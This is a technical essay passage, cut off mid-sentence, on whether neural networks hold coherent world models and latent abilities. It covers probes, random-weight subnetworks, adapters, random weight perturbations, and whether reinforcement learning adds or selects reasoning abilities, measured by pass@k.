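A model can also predict well and pass the probe test without a consistent picture of what it is predicting. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain why legal moves are weak evidence of such a picture. Their example is a game like Connect Four with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which the players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random keeps no record of the grid, yet its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

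For a more realistic test, they trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, based on taxi rides. Each route gave a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as "north" and "east". One model learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. The first model found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

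Vafa and colleagues then ran two tests of consistency. If two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different situations, it should recognise the continuations that are possible after only one of them. The table gives the scores, on which a true map would get 100 throughout:

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same situation, same continuations | Different situations told apart |
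|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 |
| Random walks | about 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |

The probe could almost always read the current intersection from the third model, but the continuations the model allowed still depended on the route taken to that intersection. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the model's directions had streets with impossible orientations and roads that would have to pass over others.

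Such errors matter when conditions change. When the researchers forced a detour at 1% of the turns, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two thirds. Almost all of the random-walk model's routes were still valid with detours at 10% of the turns. Training data also mattered in Othello, where a model trained on random games passed the consistency tests and one trained on championship games failed them.

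General-purpose language models had the same problem with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues were possible, and it scored 21 out of 100 on the first consistency test.

These tests depend on a cutoff, because a language model gives every continuation some probability. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave each of its steps a probability above 1%, so a small difference near the cutoff can look like an inconsistency. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the cutoff by playing chess against the model. Their attacking program always picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

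The researchers trained 24 models. On ordinary games, the models with the most training data predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. Against the attacker, a model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games. A model trained on 16 million human games did so in about 39% of games, and in 86% when the game began with 60 random moves.

Balogh and Jelasity also chose moves that would mislead a probe of the board. When the model trained on human games then made an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the board the probe read, so the model's prediction didn't follow from that board. They conclude that the probed board has no causal role in most of their models. That conclusion is too strong for the networks as a whole, because their probe reads only the last layer, where the network has almost finished making its prediction. The edits to Othello-GPT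 took effect from the fourth of its eight layers onwards.

### Orbits with and without Newton

Physics offers a similar test, because Newton's law of gravity gives a short rule for the force between two bodies:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits in 10 million solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

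They then trained the model a little further to output the force on each planet. If it had already been computing forces, a few examples should have been enough, but its force predictions were poor. They also used a program that searches for formulas to summarise these predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time, and none was Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. The program found Newton's law in every sample when it was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

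Vafa and colleagues found a milder version of this in Othello. When they trained models further to output the board, the boards were often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The models had kept "enough of" the board for their original task. This result is compatible with the accurate probes of Othello-GPT, because those probes had 3.5 million games to learn from. Probes trained on that many examples can extract information from a network even if the network doesn't make it easy to learn from a few.

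*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The vectors for these tokens start out random, so at first the vectors for neighbouring positions are no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the vectors reflected the true coordinates only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a model can't compute gravity without accurate distances.

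They therefore trained new models on the coordinates themselves, and added noise to the input so that small errors would not build up. They also varied the *context length*, the number of past positions the model could use. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). With two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well.

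A model with a long context can fit an ellipse through the past positions and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. A model that sees two positions can estimate only where the planet is and how fast it is moving, which is what Newton's law needs. On this account, the long-context model had learned a different but valid description of the orbit. Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they showed that these quantities can be read from the models, but not that the models use them to predict orbits.

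Context length, which is a design choice, influenced which description the network formed. But the long context gave more accurate predictions, so someone who only wanted to predict orbits would choose it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would work better in unfamiliar situations.

### How a language model adds

Most of these networks were small and learned a single task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its general-purpose models. The researchers built a substitute for parts of the network from units that are easier to interpret, then followed how the active units influenced one another on a given prompt.

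Researchers found that a language model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the rough size of the sum, while the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the answer must end in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, however, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of what it computes. The method the researchers found is also hard to classify. It is more general than a table of remembered sums, because many sums can share each path, but it isn't the rule a person would write down. Because the substitute only approximates the original network, a traced path is a hypothesis until someone confirms it by changing activations in the original.

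### When the search does the work

A probe is a trained classifier, so it might learn a task that the network never did. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it, which the probe can do only by memorising the label for each word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a large probe does well on both, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what the network has learned.

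A related problem is that some of the answer may be available without any learning. Untrained copies, as in the Othello study, test for this. The scoring method can also cause it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a search for board features in a chess model that scored 0.52 in the first layer, even though probes found little information about the board there. The score counted pieces still on their starting squares, which can be placed correctly without following the game.

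A network with random weights can contain a smaller network that classifies images well. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, took a Wide ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 69 million weights, and left all the weights at their random starting values. They trained a score for each weight and used only the 30% of weights with the highest scores in each layer. The resulting smaller network correctly classified 73.3% of ImageNet test images, the same as a fully trained ResNet-34 with about as many weights.

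This worked so well only when all the random weights in a layer had the same size and differed in sign. With weights from the usual bell-shaped distribution, accuracy was 68%.

Their explanation is statistical. Suppose that each possible selection of weights has a tiny chance $q$ of forming a good network. If there are $S$ selections, the chance that none of them is good is roughly

$$(1-q)^S,$$

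and $S$ grows so fast with the size of the network that this chance approaches zero. But the same reasoning applies to almost any task. A library of every possible book contains a proof of every provable theorem, but finding the right book takes about as much information as writing it.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, did the same for translation. They created a single random transformer layer and applied it repeatedly, switching off a different half of its weights each time. The resulting network scored 29.45 BLEU on the IWSLT14 German–English test, compared with 34.66 for a trained transformer. Because the weights were random, the information about German must have come from the choice of which ones to keep, which the researchers had trained on translated sentences.

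A third experiment is harder to dismiss. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, left the layers of a transformer random and trained only its *embeddings*, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into vectors and turn the final vector into predictions. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, such models reached 100% on four tasks:

- adding ten-digit numbers,
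- adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199,
- retrieving an item from earlier in a sequence,
- checking whether brackets are balanced.

Models with vectors of 16 numbers scored 27%, 1%, 8% and 87%. On the retrieval task, the wider model's attention heads had random weights but attended to the same positions as an induction circuit would, because the trained embeddings had arranged the tokens to produce that pattern.

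These models were much worse at memorising than fully trained transformers. They stored 0.41 bits per trained parameter on random input-output pairs, compared with 2.88 for the fully trained ones. They also needed vectors of 512 numbers to predict simple stories about as well as a fully trained model with vectors of 32.

### Counting the information in a search

One way to judge such results is to count how much information the search could have added. Choosing one of $K$ candidates adds at most

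$$I=\log_2 K\ \text{bits}.$$

For a *mask*, which keeps $k$ of $n$ weights and switches off the rest, the number of candidates is the number of ways to choose them, so

$$I=\log_2\binom{n}{k}\approx n\left[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right],\qquad p=\frac{k}{n}.$$

A mask that keeps half of a million weights can therefore carry almost a million bits. The mask on the Wide ResNet-50 can carry about 61 million. Choosing the best of 5,000 candidates adds only about 12 bits.

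The count shows how far luck could explain a success. Suppose that a network without an ability guesses the answers to $m$ yes-or-no questions. The chance that at least one of $K$ such networks gets them all right is at most

$$K\cdot 2^{-m}=2^{\,I-m}.$$

With 5,000 candidates and 40 questions, the probability is less than one in 200 million. With a mask of a million bits, the formula gives no protection unless the test has more than a million questions.

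Testing on new questions rules out luck in both cases, but it can't show where the ability came from. A mask that works on new images holds general knowledge about images, just as trained weights do. Because a mask can hold so much information, choosing one is best understood as another way of training a network.

The random transformers are an intermediate case. For the brackets task, Zhong and Andreas also got 100% when they left the position vectors random and trained only the vectors for the four tokens. Those token vectors contain 8,192 numbers, which could store about 3,400 bits at the rate measured on the random pairs. That is far too little to list the answers for sequences of up to 60 brackets, so the random layers must have done much of the computing. They mixed information in a general-purpose way, and the trained embeddings made that mixing useful for the task.

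The criterion gives only an upper limit on the information a search could add, and a successful search may need much less. The count must also include every choice the researchers made by looking at the results, such as the wording of prompts. A small count is informative only when the ability itself would take many more bits to describe, as translation clearly would. The label "Français:" that helped PaLM translate added a few bits at most, so it can't have supplied the knowledge of French.

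If someone tries 5,000 random changes to the weights of a pretrained model and keeps the best version, the choice adds only 12 bits of information, so any complex ability in that version must come almost entirely from pretraining. By contrast, patching attention patterns from a later checkpoint into an earlier one brings in many numbers from a model that already solves the prompt.

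## Can a small change bring out an ability the model does not show?

If a model reliably answers new questions correctly, its weights support the ability. Wrong answers may mean that the ability is missing or that the prompt failed to bring it out. As the essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) wrote about GPT-3, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A *latent ability* is one that the weights support but that the model does not show under ordinary prompting. *Elicitation* is bringing out such an ability with a better prompt, a different way of sampling or a small change to the model.

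Gwern's essay *GPT 3* gives several examples of GPT-3 failing at a task because of the prompt. The model did much better at arithmetic when the numbers were written with commas, which change how the numbers split into tokens. Better prompts also raised its score on Word in Context above 70%, with no change to the architecture or weights. Brown and colleagues had reported chance-level results on that task and suspected that the left-to-right architecture was the cause.

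The essay concludes that the test of an ability is whether any prompt brings it out, not whether a particular one does. This is right, but nobody can try every prompt, so under a strict reading, failed prompts could never show that a model lacks an ability. A long search could also supply an ability instead of revealing it, since a prompt can contain the answer. This concern is greater for methods that change the model itself.

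### Fine-tuning as a forecast

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model a little further, usually on examples of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used it to predict when an emergent ability would appear. They used checkpoints of the 3, 7 and 13 billion-weight models in OpenLLaMA, an open model family. Their tests included GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

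With only a few examples in the prompt, the models had the same kind of loss threshold that Du and colleagues had found. After fine-tuning, the scores began to rise at a higher loss, so weaker models were already above chance. More fine-tuning examples moved this point further towards weak models. Snell and colleagues described the pattern with two formulas:

$$\text{score}=A\,\max\bigl(E(D)-L,\;0\bigr)+B,\qquad E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C.$$

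$L$ is a checkpoint's pretraining loss, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and $E(D)$ is the loss at which scores begin to rise. $B$ is the score before the rise, and $A$ sets how steeply scores rise. They fitted the constants to weak checkpoints that all scored at chance when prompted. Then they set $D$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

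On four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. In some cases it needed only models trained with a quarter of the computation at which the ability appears. Larger open models had already succeeded on these tests, so Snell and colleagues could check the forecasts immediately.

Fine-tuning on hundreds of worked examples can teach a new ability as well as bring out an existing one, so the earlier rise does not show that the weak models already had the ability. But the weakest checkpoints stayed near chance after the same fine-tuning, so the examples helped only when pretraining had already supplied something to build on.

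Designers can use this method to compare two small trial models even if both score at chance. Snell and colleagues used it to compare sets of pretraining data with little compute. It might also rank two architectures, but only if the relation between fine-tuned and prompted scores is the same for both.

### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried a much cruder change. They added random noise to every weight of a pretrained model and checked whether it got better at a task. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $s$ for the score, their *solution density* is the chance that a random change $\epsilon$ improves the score by at least a margin $m$:

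$$\delta(m)=P\bigl[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\bigr],\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise for each weight comes from a bell curve of width $\sigma$, which they set to 0.005.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of changed models that matched or beat the original on GSM8K rose from 0% at 0.5 billion weights to 64% at 32 billion. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. Some of this growth may only mean that larger models tolerate noise better, because a change that did nothing would also count as a match. However, the share also grew with model size when Gan and Isola required an improvement of 5%. They call the region around a large pretrained model's weights a *thicket* of experts.

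They also asked whether the improved models were better all round or only at particular tasks. They ranked 500 random changes on each of seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, then compared the rankings. The rankings were less correlated in larger models, and they concluded that the changed models are specialists, good at some tasks and worse at others. The lower correlation does not prove this by itself, because random variation in the scores would also make the rankings less correlated.

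Their method for using the thicket, RandOpt, is simple guessing and voting:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, each with different random noise in its weights.
2. Score every copy on 200 training examples and keep the best 50.
3. Let these 50 answer each new question, and take the most common answer.

With models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning for the same amount of training computation. The comparison favors RandOpt because it combines 50 answers per question by voting, while the usual methods give one answer. When Gan and Isola added voting to the other methods, most of the advantage disappeared.

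Pretraining was essential to RandOpt, which scored near zero on networks without it and did not help a small GPT-2 model. In a toy experiment, some small changes to a network that had learned to continue many kinds of curve produced useful variants, whereas small changes to an untrained network did almost nothing. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, so there was little room for improvement.

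Much of the improvement came from formatting. The 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with RandOpt scored 86.7% on GSM8K. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. Formatting therefore accounted for about three fifths of the newly credited answers, and a strict grading program gives these the same credit as answers with corrected mathematics.

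### What 400 bits can hold

Picking the single best of 5,000 guesses adds, as before, only about 12 bits of information. RandOpt picks 50, which adds at most

$$\log_2\binom{5000}{50}\approx 400\ \text{bits}.$$

Gan and Isola drew the billions of random numbers in each guess without regard to the task, and used the task only to select among the guesses.

At eight bits per character, 400 bits is a text of 50 characters. That is far too short to teach a model how to solve word problems, so the solutions must come almost entirely from pretraining. But it is long enough for an instruction such as "Put the answer after four hash signs", which has 36 characters. A small number of bits therefore shows that the ability was already in the pretrained weights, but not whether the original model was missing a step of reasoning or just a convention for writing the answer.

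### The same gains from a frozen model

The weights don't need to change at all. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then recovered much of the improvement by changing a single layer. They then left all the weights unchanged and altered only the *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives all possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities.

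For each guess, they drew one random number per token in the vocabulary and added it to that token's score at every step and for every question. One version might use "so" instead of "therefore" slightly more often throughout. They selected the best 50 versions and combined their answers by vote, as in RandOpt. As a baseline, they sampled 50 answers from the unchanged model and combined them by vote, with no selection.

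These are the percentages of correct answers for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model. The random token preferences are the best 50 of 1,000 guesses, and the random weights are the best 50 of 5,000:

| Test | One answer | Sampling and voting | Random token preferences | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.4 | 91.9 | 89.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 63.3 | 77.7 | 81.3 | 80.7 |
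| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 38.0 | 49.8 | 52.5 | 48.3 |
| MBPP (short Python exercises) | 64.3 | 74.4 | 73.2 | 76.1 |

With 1,000 guesses, random weights scored only 74.7% on MATH-500. When Dufour and colleagues gave both methods 5,000 guesses, they found no significant difference on 22 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Each method did better on three of the other six.

Sampling many answers and choosing the most common one adds no information through the selection, yet it accounts for most of the gain on this model. Suppose a model finds the right answer in 40% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. One attempt will usually fail, but a vote among 50 will almost always succeed. The ability was already in the weights, but single attempts were unreliable, and voting made the final answer reliable.

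Selection helped more with weaker models, whose samples are too often wrong for voting to correct them. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model scored at most 34.3% using voting and 37.4% using random weights with selection. But some gains don't reflect skill at the task. In classifying chemical reactions, selection raised the same model's score from at most 6.9% to 24.9%, mainly because the selected versions named the most common class in 76% of cases. Always naming that class would have scored 31.9%.

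These results weaken the idea that random changes uncover specialised experts, since a network can gain as much without any change to its internal computations on the same text. If anything, they strengthen the case for latent abilities, because the gain must come from what the frozen network already computes. Dufour and colleagues tested models only up to 7 billion weights, and the thickets may matter more in larger models, where Gan and Isola found them densest.

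### One vector for every question

Random search is a poor way to look for a latent ability. A trained change can be much more precise, but it can also hold much more information, so it needs a different kind of check. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined whether the change has to depend on the question. If adaptation only switches on an ability, the same change should work for every question, because the model already computes whatever differs between them, whereas the effect of adaptation should vary with the question if it teaches a new computation.

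They began with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix and trains an addition $\Delta W$, which is the product of two narrow matrices and so has relatively few numbers to learn. When the model processes input $x$, a matrix receives some vector $z(x)$. If $\mu$ is the average of these vectors over many inputs, then LoRA's contribution splits into

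$$\Delta W\,z(x)=\underbrace{\Delta W\,\mu}_{\text{shared by all inputs}}+\underbrace{\Delta W\,(z(x)-\mu)}_{\text{specific to this input}}.$$

Gröger and colleagues trained LoRAs for 18 models on 26 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks were tasks with right answers, and nine tested behaviours such as answering in French, writing like a pirate or repeating the last word of the input. They then ran each adapted model with only the shared part, and again without it.

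The shared part of LoRA's change, which is the same for every input, kept 85% of the gain on average when used alone. Removing it left 61%, 75% or 84% of the gain, depending on the method of removal. So the shared part is enough for most of the gain, but the input-specific part can often produce most of it too.

(The paper also reports that LoRA moves different inputs in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.91, where 1 means identical directions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a LoRA with random, untrained weights scored 0.84.)

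Next, they trained the constant push directly, using a *shift adapter* that adds one learned vector to the output of each layer, at every position and for every input. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the adapter has about 43,000 trained numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA. Over the 17 tasks and 18 models, mean accuracy was 0.746 with the shift adapter, 0.745 with LoRA, 0.718 with fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.620 without adaptation.

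The two adapters also tended to succeed on the same questions. Of the questions that one of them newly solved, the other solved 82%, compared with 51% expected by chance. A shift adapter trained for one task did not help on the other 16, so it was not just making the model better in general.

Gröger and colleagues call this the *potentiality principle*, after Aristotle's distinction between having a capacity and exercising it. They argue that the pretrained model already holds the expertise for a task, and a constant shift puts it to use. They also repeated Gan and Isola's random search on the nine behaviours they studied. The search found no change that made any of the 18 models meet the study's standard for answering in French, although trained shift adapters did bring this behaviour out.

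### A cipher and a lookup table

A vector of 43,000 trained numbers could store some of the answers itself, so Gröger and colleagues included two behaviours that no model could know in advance. In the **cipher**, the model must replace the first letter of the input according to an arbitrary substitution. In the **lookup table**, it must answer with one of 26 unrelated words, depending on the first letter. If the shared part only switches on existing abilities, it should keep less of the gain here. It did, with 74% on average:

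| Benchmarks | Gain kept by the shared part alone | Gain kept without it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | 97% | 59% |
| Commonsense questions | 87% | 58% |
| School science questions | 78% | 49% |
| Law, medicine, algebra and science | 79% | 73% |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 66% | 61% |
| Expert-level questions | 69% | 66% |
| Language, persona and format | 88% | 33% |
| Copying and similar rules | 92% | 57% |
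| Cipher | 84% | 33% |
| Lookup table | 64% | 19% |

The control task, a cipher the model had to learn from the adaptation data, kept a larger share than the science questions and a much larger share than the expert-level ones. A high share alone therefore cannot show that an ability was already in the model.

In a direct test of storage, a shift adapter trained on larger tables of arbitrary pairs could hold about 200 pairs. This suggests that an adapter of this kind can add new content, but only a little.

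Testing on unseen items is more informative. After training on 8 of the 26 letters in the lookup table, the shift adapter answered 28% of the prompts that began with those letters and 0.1% of the others. With 8 examples of a language, persona or format, it achieved 59% of the gain it got from 80 examples, measured on new instructions. Eight pirate-style answers don't include the answer to a new instruction, so the model must be supplying most of it. Gröger and colleagues did not run this small-sample test on the 17 tasks, where it would have helped most.

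Another of their experiments compared what probes could read from a model's activations with what the shift adapter could learn. They gave four models lists of made-up words and six rules for choosing one of three answers. Before any adaptation, they trained probes to read the right answer from the activations. With the shift adapter, the models got 70 to 100% of answers right on rules based on the first letter or the number of words, which the probes could read. Accuracy stayed near the 33% expected from guessing on rules based on the letter count or vowel count (both modulo 3), which the probes could not read.

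One of the rules used a random table to pair word counts with answers, and the shift adapter still got at least 93% right. The added vector supplied the pairing but relied on the frozen model for the count. Adaptation can elicit one part of a task while teaching another, so it is misleading to ask whether the model already had "the ability".

Changes that depend on the input could do better. On the vowel count, a larger LoRA reached 55% and 52% in two models, compared with 37% and 36% for the shift adapter. These results are modest, but they suggest that LoRA can teach a model a computation that a constant shift cannot.

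### Multiple choice and instruction tuning

All 17 tasks have a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes or no, a list of topics, or multiple-choice options. This favours a constant vector, because the model can do the hard part while processing the question, and the vector may only have to make it output the result with the right label.

The gains fit this suspicion, because adapters helped most on tasks where the models probably already had the knowledge they needed. The shift adapter raised accuracy from 51% to 98.5% on DBpedia, a test of sorting encyclopedia articles into topics. DBpedia and a similar test with news articles account for about a third of the total gain over the 17 tasks. Accuracy rose only from 51% to 54% on medical exam questions, and from 30% to 39% on algebra problems, where always giving the most common answer would score 25%.

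There is less evidence from free text, but not all of it is negative. When one model had to work 500 assigned concepts into its answers, the shift adapter scored 0.87 and LoRA 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2. Gröger and colleagues also cite a study in which one vector per layer, trained by reinforcement learning, matched fully trained models on mathematics. That result is harder to attribute to labels because a long solution needs many correct steps, but it provides little evidence about tasks that the base model never solves.

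Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, might have installed the abilities that the adapters bring out. Fourteen of the 18 models had been through it in full. But the three base models gave similar results. The shared part kept 85% of their gain, and their mean accuracy was 0.748 with the shift adapter, 0.743 with LoRA and 0.592 without either.

Checkpoints of OLMo-2, whose training data are public, support this. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, before any instruction tuning, the shift adapter raised the 7-billion-weight model's mean accuracy on the 17 tasks from 0.56 to 0.72. Much earlier, after 105 billion tokens, neither adapter could make the model more accurate than always giving the most common answer on most of the science questions. The adapters thus depend on something that forms during pretraining, but elicitation can't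 show whether pretraining included examples of these tasks.

Failures remain hard to interpret even with a trained adapter. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the shift adapter could make OLMo-2 write in only 7 or 8 of 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. LoRA, trained on the same 160 questions per script, worked for 40 to 42. The test checked the script and rejected repetitive text, but it did not check whether the Thai made sense, so LoRA may have taught the model little more than which characters to use. Alternatively, the early model may already have been able to write some Thai, but a constant shift was the wrong way to bring that ability out. By 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter worked for 38 to 41 scripts.

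## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select existing ones?

The adapters in the experiments above learned from worked examples, which could have taught them part of an ability. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers is a standard way of training models to reason. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong without supplying a solution. It is an open question how much of the mathematical ability of a model trained this way was already in the base model.

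### Rewards for right answers

For each problem, the model samples a group of attempts. Attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final answer is correct, or if its program passes all the tests, and 0 otherwise. A common version of the method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then compares each attempt with its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive $A_i$ and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. If two of eight attempts are right, each of those two gets an $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, no attempt's reward differs from the mean, so the problem contributes nothing to the training signal.

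A model therefore can't learn directly from a problem it never solves, but it can come to solve that problem by getting better at others that share some of its steps. Much of the dispute is about how much a model can learn this way.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

To find out what a model could do before training, researchers give it many attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Drawing only $k$ answers per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and average this quantity over the problems:

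$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct and $k$ is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five answers, and 56 of them use only the eight wrong ones, so pass@5 is $1-56/252\approx0.78$. Treating the observed 20% as the true success rate would give $1-0.8^5\approx0.67$, but this method underestimates pass@k on average.

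### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did much better at pass@1, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems at $k=128$ than the same model after reinforcement learning.

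Longer training widened the gap. These are the percentages for the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on competition problems:

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

A made-up case with two problems shows how the pass@k curves can cross. Before training, a model solves one problem in 20% of its attempts and the other in 2%. Afterwards it solves the first in 90% and the second in 0.1%. Its average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) interprets the published crossings as evidence that training shifts the probability of success from some problems to others. On that interpretation,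 a crossing doesn't show that the base model limits what the trained model can solve.

Yue and colleagues argue for such a ceiling. On AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 problems, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. The base model also gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, although this comparison covered only two problems. In contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions beat its base at every $k$, so pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

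The paper's summary is a little stronger than its results support. When Yue and colleagues compared six versions of reinforcement learning on MATH-500, all six scored slightly above the base model at pass@256. The largest margin was 1.2 percentage points, or six problems, so it is fairer to say that the base model was about level with the trained models on this test than that it overtook them.

### Lucky guesses

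With enough attempts, a model can also get answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have about a 23% chance of hitting the right answer within 256 attempts and about a 64% chance within 1,024. Language models don't guess uniformly, so their chances will differ, but a high pass@k may partly reflect luck.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the models' correct answers came from sound reasoning. In GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they read the solutions to problems that each model had solved, but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had 25 such problems, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning. The base model solved seven of the remaining hard problems. Five of these had a sound solution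 and one was ambiguous. In programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely, the curves looked much the same as in mathematics.

Judging a solution by eye can be hard. In one of the two AIME solutions that the paper presents as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1924, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805. Both sums are 100 too low, but the errors cancel when the model subtracts the second from the first, so its final answer, 73, is correct. The solution is some evidence of ability because the method is valid, but a model that made only one of these errors would have got the wrong answer.

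Guessing also raises the scores of models trained with reinforcement learning, but it probably helps base models more because their answers vary more. When base models close the last of the gap at very large $k$, that may partly be due to guessing.

The case for selection is stronger on easier problems. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, took 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-weight maths model got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose its most probable next token, and right afterwards. They then sampled 64 answers per problem from the untrained model:

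| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The untrained model could already solve all 29 problems. It succeeded in almost a quarter of single attempts, too often for guessing to be a likely explanation.

In another small model, much of the apparent progress came from better formatting. After a short run of reinforcement learning, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share in the required format, correct or not, rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less. Du, Tang and colleagues reproduced most of the gain by adding a few directions to the untrained model's activations, mostly directions associated with step breaks, operators and mathematical notation. But when they trained for another 2,000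 steps, correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so some improvement in reasoning did follow the improvement in formatting.

### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

If reinforcement learning selects among outputs the base model can already produce, its effect might be concentrated in a few choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this with the 4-billion-weight base model Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems, training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

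They first tried to get the same gain by sharpening the base model's output distribution. Their method approximately raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescales, which makes likely answers even likelier. This helped somewhat on the easier MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. Long answers ended in repetition more often, so a better sampler might improve the results. Still, "sharpening", a popular name for what reinforcement learning does, is too simple a description if it means only making the most probable answers more probable.

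They then ran both models side by side. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, it had to use the trained model's choice:

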